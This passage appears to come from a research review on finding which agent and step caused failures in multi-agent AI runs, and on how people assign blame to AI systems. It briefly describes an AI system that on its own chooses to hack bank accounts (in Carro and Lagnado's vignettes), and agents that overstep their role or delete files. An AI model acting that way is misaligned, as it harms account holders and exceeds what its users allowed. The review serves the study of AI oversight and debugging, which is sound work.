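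The run failed, so Z(τ) = 1. Suppose the team would have given the right volume if it had had complete data at step 4. Then Z(τ′) = 0, so Δ = 1 for step 4. Suppose also that the coordinator could have saved the run at step 22 by ordering a second look at the paper. Then Δ = 1 for step 22 too, but step 4 is the decisive error because it came earlier. Experts also chose step 4.

The definition is vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that all later mistakes disappear, correcting even a harmless slip at step 2 would make the run succeed, and the first slip would always be the decisive error. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a clearer version, in which the system itself continues from the corrected step and may go wrong again. Under that version, some failed runs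 have no decisive error, because two independent mistakes were each enough to cause failure.

### Half an hour of expert time per run

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by software and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts in AI agents labelled the runs in three rounds. In the first, they divided the runs equally, and each expert named one agent, one step and a reason for each run in their share. They also marked any label they were unsure of. In the second, they discussed the uncertain labels until all three agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. In the third, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any that looked wrong and changed some of them.

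The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, an average of about 27 minutes per run. It took so long partly because they had to visit the websites an agent had used, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first-round labels.

The experts' written instructions also differ from the formal definition. Under the instructions, an expert chooses the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of that agent's steps. Suppose a web agent misses a figure at step 4 and another agent makes a glaring arithmetic error at step 9. If correcting either mistake would have saved the run, the definition selects step 4, but an expert following the instructions may well choose step 9. The experts also didn't rerun anything when they judged what a correction would have achieved.

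### Reading the trace whole, in steps or in halves

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having a language model, GPT-4o, find the labelled error:

- The model reads the whole trace and names the agent and the step.
- The model reads one more step at a time and says whether the latest step contains an error. The search stops at the first yes.
- The model says which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

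These are the average accuracies over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the agents' task:

| Strategy | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The averages give the 58 long runs as much weight as the 126 short ones. If every run counts equally, going step by step finds the right step in 16.5% of runs and random choice finds it in 14.4%, a difference of about four runs.

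The best strategy depends on whether the reviewer is scored on naming the agent or the step. Seeing the whole run helps with naming the agent, because the reviewer has to choose among a few candidates and understand what each was supposed to do. Naming the step requires finding one detail among many, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models often lose track of details in a long text.

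The ranking changes again when near misses count as correct. On the long runs, if an answer can be one step away from the label, going step by step scores 14.7% and reading the whole trace scores 12.1%. If it can be up to five steps away, reading the whole trace scores 43.1% and going step by step scores 33.6%. An engineer willing to check five steps on either side of the suspected one would therefore do better by having the whole trace read at once.

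The step-by-step strategy also covers roughly only the first of the four questions about step 12, because it checks whether a step contains an error that could hinder the work. If the agent made an error and later corrected it, a correct "yes" still ends the search at the wrong step.

False alarms have the same effect, and one becomes more likely with each step the model checks. If the model wrongly flags 10% of sound steps and recognises the decisive error 90% of the time, it finds an error at step 12 with probability 0.9¹¹ × 0.9, or 28%, because it must first pass eleven sound steps. For an error at step 50, the probability is 0.5%. If it wrongly flags only 2% of sound steps, it still finds the error at step 50 only a third of the time. Accuracy in the experiment did fall sharply as the runs got longer, and all three strategies were close to zero on the longest.

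Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the strategies by having the model read the whole trace to choose an agent, then go step by step through only that agent's actions. On the long runs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used almost nine times as much text as a single reading of the whole trace.

### How one wrong answer ruins a halving search

Halving needs few questions, about five for a run of 20 steps and seven for one of 128. But no later question can correct a wrong answer. Suppose the decisive error is step 12 of 20. Following the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues give, a search with correct answers goes like this:

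| Question | Correct answer | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the error in steps 1–10? | No | 11–20 |
| Is it in steps 11–15? | Yes | 11–15 |
| Is it in steps 11–13? | Yes | 11–13 |
| Is it in steps 11–12? | Yes | 11–12 |
| Is it step 11? | No | 12 |

If each answer is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the search finds step 12 with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Now suppose the model gets the first question wrong and says that the error is in steps 1–10. The search can no longer reach step 12. The model next checks steps 1–5, then steps 6–8, then step 9, and each time correctly answers that the error is not there. The search then wrongly identifies step 10 as the error because it is the only step left.

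A wrong answer to any of the five questions rules out step 12, but earlier mistakes tend to make the search end further from it. If only the last answer is wrong, the search ends at step 11, close enough that someone can find step 12 by reading the surrounding steps. If the first answer is wrong, the search can end as far away as step 1.

Taking the majority answer from three reviewers on each question would raise the probability of success from 59% to 87% if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely for three copies of one model. A safeguard that takes less work is to check the step finally selected against the whole trace, and return to the first question if that step doesn't explain the failure.

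### What the reviewer is allowed to see

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Who&When omits evidence that developers normally have. Its traces show what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages the agent received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from these outputs. Part of the low accuracy may therefore come from questions that nobody could answer from the trace.

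The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the agents' inputs, their configuration and the design of each system. The best method tested without reruns was a software agent that could search the trace and look up what it needed. It identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of runs and the step that caused it in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system information, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

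In this test, reading the whole trace was also better than going step by step for identifying the failing step (28.1% against 16.7%). Halving came last, at 12.9%. Zhang and colleagues had found that going step by step was better than reading the whole trace.

Jin and colleagues then found that going step by step was again more accurate than judging the whole trace at once. This held in all 18 comparisons, which covered three newer language models and six sets of runs, including two from TraceElephant. On one of the TraceElephant sets, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 29.4% step by step and 14.9% with the whole trace. The results may differ from Chen and colleagues' because the models were given different information, since whole-trace accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiment also fell to about 16% without the inputs and system information. But the models and prompts differed too,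 so an organiser can't assume that either method will be more accurate on a new system.

### Splitting by subtask or by suspicion

Step-by-step reading and halving cut the trace by position, much as OpenAI's program cut novels by length. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a method that splits the trace by what the agents were trying to do. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and achieved. It then links these records into a causal graph that shows which results later steps used.

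For each subtask, the model writes criteria for success, such as what the agents had to find and what evidence they had to check. Working backwards, it looks for subtasks that failed their criteria, then for the agents responsible, then for individual steps. Finally, it checks whether each suspected error began at that step or came from an earlier one, and whether a later step corrected it. These checks resemble some of the four questions about step 12, but the model does them by reasoning about the trace, without running anything.

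When given the correct answer to the task, CHIEF found the right step in 52.0% of the short runs in Who&When and 29.3% of the long ones. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On the long runs, adding only the graph raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. The full method reached 77.6% agent accuracy. The graph therefore helped much more when the model also had instructions for searching it.

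Jin and colleagues later tested CHIEF and the simple strategies with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which makes for a fairer comparison. These are the shares of runs in which each found the right step:

| Runs | Whole trace | Step by step | CHIEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 22.0% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Who&When, long | 10.3% | 21.3% | 24.1% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.5% | 23.9% | 23.5% |
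| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 9.6% | 11.1% | 25.2% |

CHIEF was clearly better than going step by step on two of the four sets. On the other two, the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Wang and colleagues warn that a false link in the graph can lead to a wrong verdict.

Sun and colleagues' two-stage method splits the task more simply. The model first lists a few suspicious steps, then rereads the whole trace with that list and chooses one. It can make the list by checking the steps in order, without stopping at the first suspicious one, or by looking for two patterns the researchers specified in advance. One pattern is a loop, in which an agent keeps giving similar commands. The other is an agent overstepping its role, for example by ending a run, which only the coordinator should do.

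Lists based on these patterns gave the best results with GPT-4o. The model found the right step in 15 of 54 long runs (27.8%), compared with 8.8% for the best older strategy. In the run about the dragon's diet, the list contained steps 3, 4, 6, 8 and 50, because the coordinator had repeated an instruction. The model then chose step 4, whereas the answer from a single reading of the whole trace had been the warning at step 22.

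A control with randomly chosen lists shows how much of the gain came from identifying suspicious steps. On the long runs, random lists led to the right step in 8 of 54 cases, and the patterns led to it about twice as often. On the short runs, random lists led to the right step in 40 of 126 cases and the patterns in 42, so most of the apparent improvement there must have another cause, perhaps the wording of the final prompt.

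The list also limits what the second reading can achieve. On the long runs, a list of five suspects included the labelled step only 43% of the time. When the list missed it, the model could still choose that step, because it had the whole trace, but the list drew its attention to other steps.

### How far to trust the expert's answer

All these scores measure agreement with experts, who don't always agree with one another. Before any discussion, the experts who labelled TraceElephant had an alpha of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step. If two experts would name the same step by chance about 5% of the time, an alpha of 0.64 means they named the same one about 66% of the time. Discussion then produces a single label, which could still be wrong if the more persuasive expert was mistaken.

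Some disagreement comes from differing definitions of the step that caused the failure. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking account of each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, they blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that invented the fact, if correcting that error would have saved the run. In the run about the dragon's diet, Sun and colleagues counted step 22 as a wrong answer, but it could be right under Chen and colleagues' definition if the coordinator was responsible for checking the extracted data.

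According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the 12,326 labels in a later dataset, *Who&When Pro*, come from replaying a run up to a certain step and inserting one error, so the researchers know where the error is. In Jin and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reading found 60% to 64% of these errors, about twice its score on the short runs in Who&When. The cleaner labels may have helped, but inserted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. Random choice also scored higher on this dataset.

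Experts agree much more when they classify causes by observable signs. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Engineers assigned each incident to one of four categories, using a rulebook that lists signs such as timeouts, invalid model weights and faulty machines. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled a second time, kappa was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00).

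Classifying an incident is easier than finding one step among fifty. The engineers chose among four categories, using reports in which someone had often already explained the cause. They had also revised the rulebook after two people disagreed on a trial set.

Under one of their rules, the engineers choose whichever contributing cause the summary mentions first. Two engineers who follow this rule can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a faulty machine caused a series of timeouts, and the summary mentions the timeouts first. Both engineers will blame the software that runs the model, although replacing the machine would have prevented the incident.

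Agreement among AI judges has the same weakness. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had a language model score other models' explanations of failures against combined human annotations. Two alternative judges ranked the models in much the same order. Their agreement makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the choice of judge, but it can't reveal mistakes in the annotations because all three judges used the same ones.

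A label may also describe something that happens in most runs, whether they fail or not. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST, a classification of 14 kinds of failure based on 150 traces. The MAST study found that agents often failed to verify their work even in successful runs. A reviewer who sees only failed runs could easily mistake such behaviour for the cause.

### When a rerun can replace the judgement

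To test whether a step caused the failure, the organiser can correct that step and rerun the trace. This requires a working copy of the agents' environment, a correct action to substitute, and a reliable way to score the result. The organiser also needs to rerun some copies with the correction and others with the original mistake, because an agent that acts partly at random may succeed on a second try even if nothing has changed.

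Suppose the team looking for the fish bag succeeds in 12 of 20 reruns with complete data at step 4, and in 4 of 20 with the original, incomplete data. The correction raises the success rate by about 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 68. A single rerun would be much less reliable, because at these rates it would fail 40% of the time with the correction and succeed 20% of the time without it.

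When chance affects the outcome, a correction changes the probability of success, which the strict definition doesn't account for. The organiser has to decide how large an increase makes an error decisive.

When nobody knows the correct action, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes letting the agent decide again at the suspected step and continue from there, many times. But rerunning from an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision. Suppose the agent makes a fatal choice at step 12 in 30% of runs, and no other step matters. Reruns of a failed run from step 3 will then succeed 70% of the time, so step 3 seems important. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference. Here that is step 12, because reruns from any later step always fail.

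This rule can conflict with the search for the earliest decisive error. If the agent makes a mistake at step 3 and misses a chance to repair it at step 12, the failure step is 12 under Shah's rule but may be 3 under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

Sometimes two errors cause a failure only when they occur together. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time, independently, and the run fails only if both do. In a failed run, redoing one step while keeping the other error lowers the probability of failure from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 points. These add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps lowers the probability to 9%, a reduction of only 91 points.

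Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. Keeping the first error raises the probability of failure by 70 points if the second error is also kept (from 30% to 100%), and by 21 points if it isn't (from 9% to 30%). The average is 45.5 points for each error, which adds up to 91. In a simulation, Shah's software gave 44 and 45 points. He tested it only on artificial cases with known causes, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

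Restoring the situation is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved copies had left out the random-number generator's position, and including it removed every difference. The final score was the same in all cases, so checking only whether the run succeeded would not have revealed the problem.

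To catch such errors, an organiser should first restore the state, rerun the agent without correcting anything, and compare the result with the original run. Language models supplied over the internet may not repeat their answers exactly, so the organiser may have to compare success rates instead. If the mistake changed something outside the record, the organiser has to undo that change as well as correct the record. For example, if an agent deleted a file at step 4, the rerun has to start from before the deletion or restore the file.

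So far, reruns have brought mixed gains in accuracy. On TraceElephant, testing suspected steps this way raised the number of correctly identified steps from 67 to 73 out of 220. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, FAMAS, which analyses repeated reruns statistically, found the right step in 41.4% of the long Who&When runs. FAMAS did better than CHIEF on those runs but used nearly eight times as much text, and it did much worse than CHIEF on the short runs. These figures may undervalue reruns because they treat the experts' labels as correct. If a rerun showed that an expert had blamed the wrong step, that result would be marked wrong.

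Reviewers are still useful where reruns are possible, because they can reduce the number of reruns needed. Testing all 20 steps of a run, with 20 corrected and 20 uncorrected reruns for each, would take 800 reruns. If reviewers can narrow the search to three steps, it takes 120.

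## How people without AI training explain an AI's failures

In most of those tests a language model read the trace, and people only supplied the labels. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked people who played strategy games but didn't know AI technology to look for faults in an AI agent that played one. They gave about half of the participants a fixed series of questions to work through.

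### Reviewing a lost game in seven steps

The procedure, After-Action Review for AI, adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised for assessing soldiers' decisions. It has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the domain, here the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at one decision.
4. An assessor says what did happen.
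5. The assessor says why.
6. The assessor writes down what this decision taught them.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for every decision, the assessor writes down what they learned overall.

The 65 participants had each played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, and none had taken a class in AI. A coin flip put 33 of them in the group with the procedure and 32 in the group without it. After a tutorial, everyone watched the agent lose a game in which two sides buy troops to destroy each other's bases. The game paused at two decisions, and participants had up to 40 minutes at each to find problems in the agent's reasoning.

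Both groups saw the same diagram of that reasoning. The agent chooses a move by predicting the resulting state of the game and estimating its chance of winning from there. Khanna and colleagues call a visibly bad decision a failure and the mistaken reasoning behind it a fault. Participants had to find the ten faults. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy's only building for making them could produce just one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one soldier and 0.1% if it bought two. The agent had made mistakes like these on its own, but the researchers exaggerated some that people in a pilot study had rarely noticed.

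Everyone wrote down what the agent did at each decision. The group with the procedure also wrote why they thought it did that and what they would have changed. They could label the problems they found, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
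| Share of reports that were real faults (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of faults people found. The paper's statement that they were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault comes from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference between two probabilities. The gain in precision is less certain (p = 0.046). But about seven extra reports per person yielded about 1.5 extra faults, a better rate than either group's average, so the procedure did more than make people guess more often.

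It is unclear which part of the procedure helped, because people who used it got the questions, the labels and the fixed order together. They also spent significantly longer on the task. One person answered all the questions about a decision, so the experiment tested the value of structure but not the effect of dividing the questions among several people. It also had no group of AI experts, so it is unknown how many of the ten faults an expert would have found in the same two-hour session.

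Participants also never had to decide whether a fault had caused the agent to lose the game. For example, an impossible prediction about a move the agent didn't make may have done no harm.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

Choosing a cause is a separate judgement, and people have strong habits in how they make it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies in which people from Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame. They also rated how well each party could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without its contribution.

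The second study, with about 160 people, varied the AI system's autonomy:

- With low autonomy, a user told the AI system to make money by hacking accounts at a particular bank, and it did so.
- With moderate autonomy, the user only told it to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking by itself.
- With high autonomy, the user mentioned his political plans, and the AI system decided by itself both to seek money and to hack accounts for it.

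Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI system when the system had low autonomy (82 against 62), but rated the AI system as more of a cause when its autonomy was moderate (80 against 51) or high (78 against 48). Ratings did not differ significantly between moderate and high autonomy, even though the AI system chose its own goal only at high autonomy.

In the third study the two parties swapped roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. Combining the two studies gives a causal rating for the same act by each:

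| Act | By a person | By an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack accounts | 82 | 56 |
| Hacked accounts because the other said so | 84 | 62 |
| Told the other only to make money quickly | 51 | 27 |
| Chose to hack accounts and did it | 93 | 80 |

People rated the person as more causal than the AI system in all four rows, by 13 to 26 points. In each row, the two figures come from separately recruited groups whose average ages differed by seven years, so some of the gap may reflect who took part. The stories also differed slightly. For example, the AI system was described as "rogue" when it gave the explicit order.

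People also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. By contrast, swapping the person and the AI system changed these ratings by at most 8 points, and none of the changes was significant. Within the low-autonomy story, people thought the losses about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI system (22), but still rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Someone who says that a person was "more of a cause" may therefore not mean that correcting the person's action would have made more difference. An organiser who wants to know the effect of a correction should ask about it directly and avoid the word "cause".

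In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the moderate-autonomy story, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although he had done the same thing. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so rating the components didn't require participants to lower the user's rating. Dividing one part of a case can thus change how people judge another part that stays the same. Participants also rated the tool above the language model (78 against 69), perhaps because it acted last. Reviewers of a team of agents could similarly blame the agent that copied a wrong figure more than the one that told it where to look.

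None of these stories has a correct answer, so the ratings show people's habits but not how often people are wrong. Readers also got every relevant fact in a few paragraphs, whereas reviewers of a trace have to find the facts themselves.

### Accidents after a handover

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied how potential jurors divide fault when a machine hands control to a person shortly before something goes wrong. In his first study, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read about 16 accidents involving a partly self-driving car. Some drivers had taken the wheel only moments earlier, in a sudden rainstorm, and some had hardly driven manually for months. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI system).

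The average answer was 12.5, and no accident averaged above 28. Participants still mostly blamed the driver when Avery replaced the AI system on the scale with its developers (12.5) or the company (15.4). Carro and Lagnado's participants held a developer strongly responsible, but that developer had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Those participants also rated each party on a separate scale, whereas on Avery's scale, blaming the developers more meant blaming the driver less.

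Avery then tested whether the wording mattered by asking 35 people about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause. The answers hardly differed. One question defined a factual cause as an action without which the event would not have happened. People attributed even this kind of cause mostly to the driver, although an accident can have two such causes. The single scale may have prevented them from indicating both. Each person also answered all the questions about one accident, which encourages consistent answers.

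Another experiment provides better evidence that people treat a machine differently. Avery told 130 people about a judge who received a recommendation and then set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. Half were told that the recommendation came from an AI system, and half that it came from a human expert with the same record. On a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 37.6 with the AI system and 46.8 with the expert, a significant difference. Avery calls this a bias, but some participants may reasonably have thought that a judge should check a machine's advice more carefully than a colleague's.

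In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read that handovers make it hard for the person taking over to perform well. Their answers averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. The added text stated plainly that handovers set people up to fail, so it came close to telling participants what to answer. Answers also varied more among those who read it, so it seems to have divided them. The result shows that instructions can shift a shared leaning, but there was no correct division of fault against which to check whether they improved the judgement.

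### Which of the four questions a lay reviewer can answer

Suppose the company's revenue rose 20%, from $100 million to $120 million. At step 12, the agent took the starting figure of $80 million from the wrong year's table, so it reported 50% growth.

A lay reviewer can plausibly judge whether step 12 was wrong, provided she sees the table the agent saw. Like the impossible troop numbers, the mistake breaks a rule of the subject, so recognising it requires no knowledge of AI. If the agent had instead sent a badly formed database query, the reviewer would need to know the database. Judging one proposed step should also be easier than finding ten faults in a large diagram, but Khanna and colleagues did not test that.

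She can often also follow the $80 million figure through the trace to see whether later steps relied on the error. This is harder if the agent shortens its notes as it works, because the figure can disappear while a conclusion based on it remains. She then needs help from someone who knows how the system stores information.

Anyone can answer part of the question about correction by working out that $100 million, put through the same calculation, gives the right answer of 20%. But the agent might have acted differently after reading a different figure, and judging whether it would have takes knowledge of the system or a rerun. Carro and Lagnado's participants could estimate what would have happened without the hacker because they had read in the story how each act led to the next.

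Lay reviewers are least suited to ruling out an earlier decisive error, which requires searching the whole trace. People with the procedure had a 23% chance of noticing each fault in the game. If three reviewers each have the same chance of noticing an earlier error, and they miss errors independently, at least two will miss it 86% of the time, and the majority will wrongly report that there was none. Counting an error if any reviewer reports it would reduce the misses to 45%. But at the rates in that experiment, three people would also submit about 40 reports, most of them false alarms, and someone more knowledgeable would have to check them.

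### Where a vote would keep the bias

Such misses may differ from person to person, but people often share the same leanings about humans and machines. If an employee had approved the wrong table before the agent used it, Avery's results suggest that most reviewers would blame the employee, even if the approval was a formality. In his car study, the average answer was about 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint of the scale, so almost any three participants would have outvoted someone who blamed the AI system.

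A majority vote can strengthen a mild leaning. If answers in the bail study followed a bell curve, the reported average and spread imply that about 70% of people leaned towards blaming the judge over the AI system. A majority of three randomly chosen participants would then blame the judge 79% of the time, and a majority of 21 would do so about 98% of the time. If the leaning is a mistake, adding voters makes the wrong verdict more likely, and misleading evidence limits voting in the same way.

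Reviewers may be biased in the AI's favour when they answer the question about step 12 itself. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. The teachers knew how to grade, so familiarity with the subject does not remove the problem. Reviewers who show the same deference would accept a doubtful step because an AI agent took it.

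People's beliefs about AI affect which way they lean when assigning blame. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that people who believed automation was perfect blamed the AI system more for a failure and the human analyst less. Reviewers recruited from one company that is enthusiastic about AI might therefore all err in a different direction from Avery's jurors. An organiser could hide from reviewers whether a person or an AI system took each step, although none of these experiments tried that.

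### No direct test so far

We found no published experiment in which lay or junior reviewers answered subtasks about why an AI system failed, and experts judged the same failures without splitting the judgement into subtasks. Older crowdsourcing research may contain one.

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, comes closest. Ten software developers with at most five years' experience and ten people in non-technical jobs tried to identify the root cause of failures by an AI agent that writes code. Each person saw three failures: one as a bare trace, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as a structured report with a diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes. These are the average scores for accuracy:

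| | Bare trace | Chatbot's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical participants | 18% | 52% | 76% |

The structured report includes the root cause, so participants could score well by repeating it. GPT-4, which classified the failures for the reports, had classified 26 of 32 correctly, and Joshi doesn't show separately what participants concluded when it was wrong. They may well have believed the wrong classifications, since the reports raised the non-technical participants' confidence from 2.1 to 5.6 on a 7-point scale.

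The scores for the bare trace are more informative, although each comes from only ten people. They suggest that splitting would not have to achieve much. If a lay reviewer reading the whole trace is right 18% of the time, single reviewers who answer each of the four questions with 65% accuracy would do as well on true claims under "all must hold". Matching the developers' 42% would take about 80% accuracy on each question. However, Joshi's participants had to find the cause themselves, whereas reviewers answering the four questions only check a cause that somebody has already proposed.

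Two other studies have no verdict to compare. *AgentStepper* (2026) gave twelve computer science students 12 minutes to find the bug behind an agent's failure and asked them 14 questions about an agent's run. The questions measured how well the students understood the run, and the answers did not combine into a judgement of the cause. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked users about five kinds of agent failure but told them there were no right or wrong answers.

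The game that Khanna and colleagues used would be a good starting point for a direct test, because they knew the ten faults in advance. Researchers would first have to replay the game with each fault corrected, to find out which ones kept the agent from winning. They could then give each question to a different player and add a group of AI experts who review the game as a whole.
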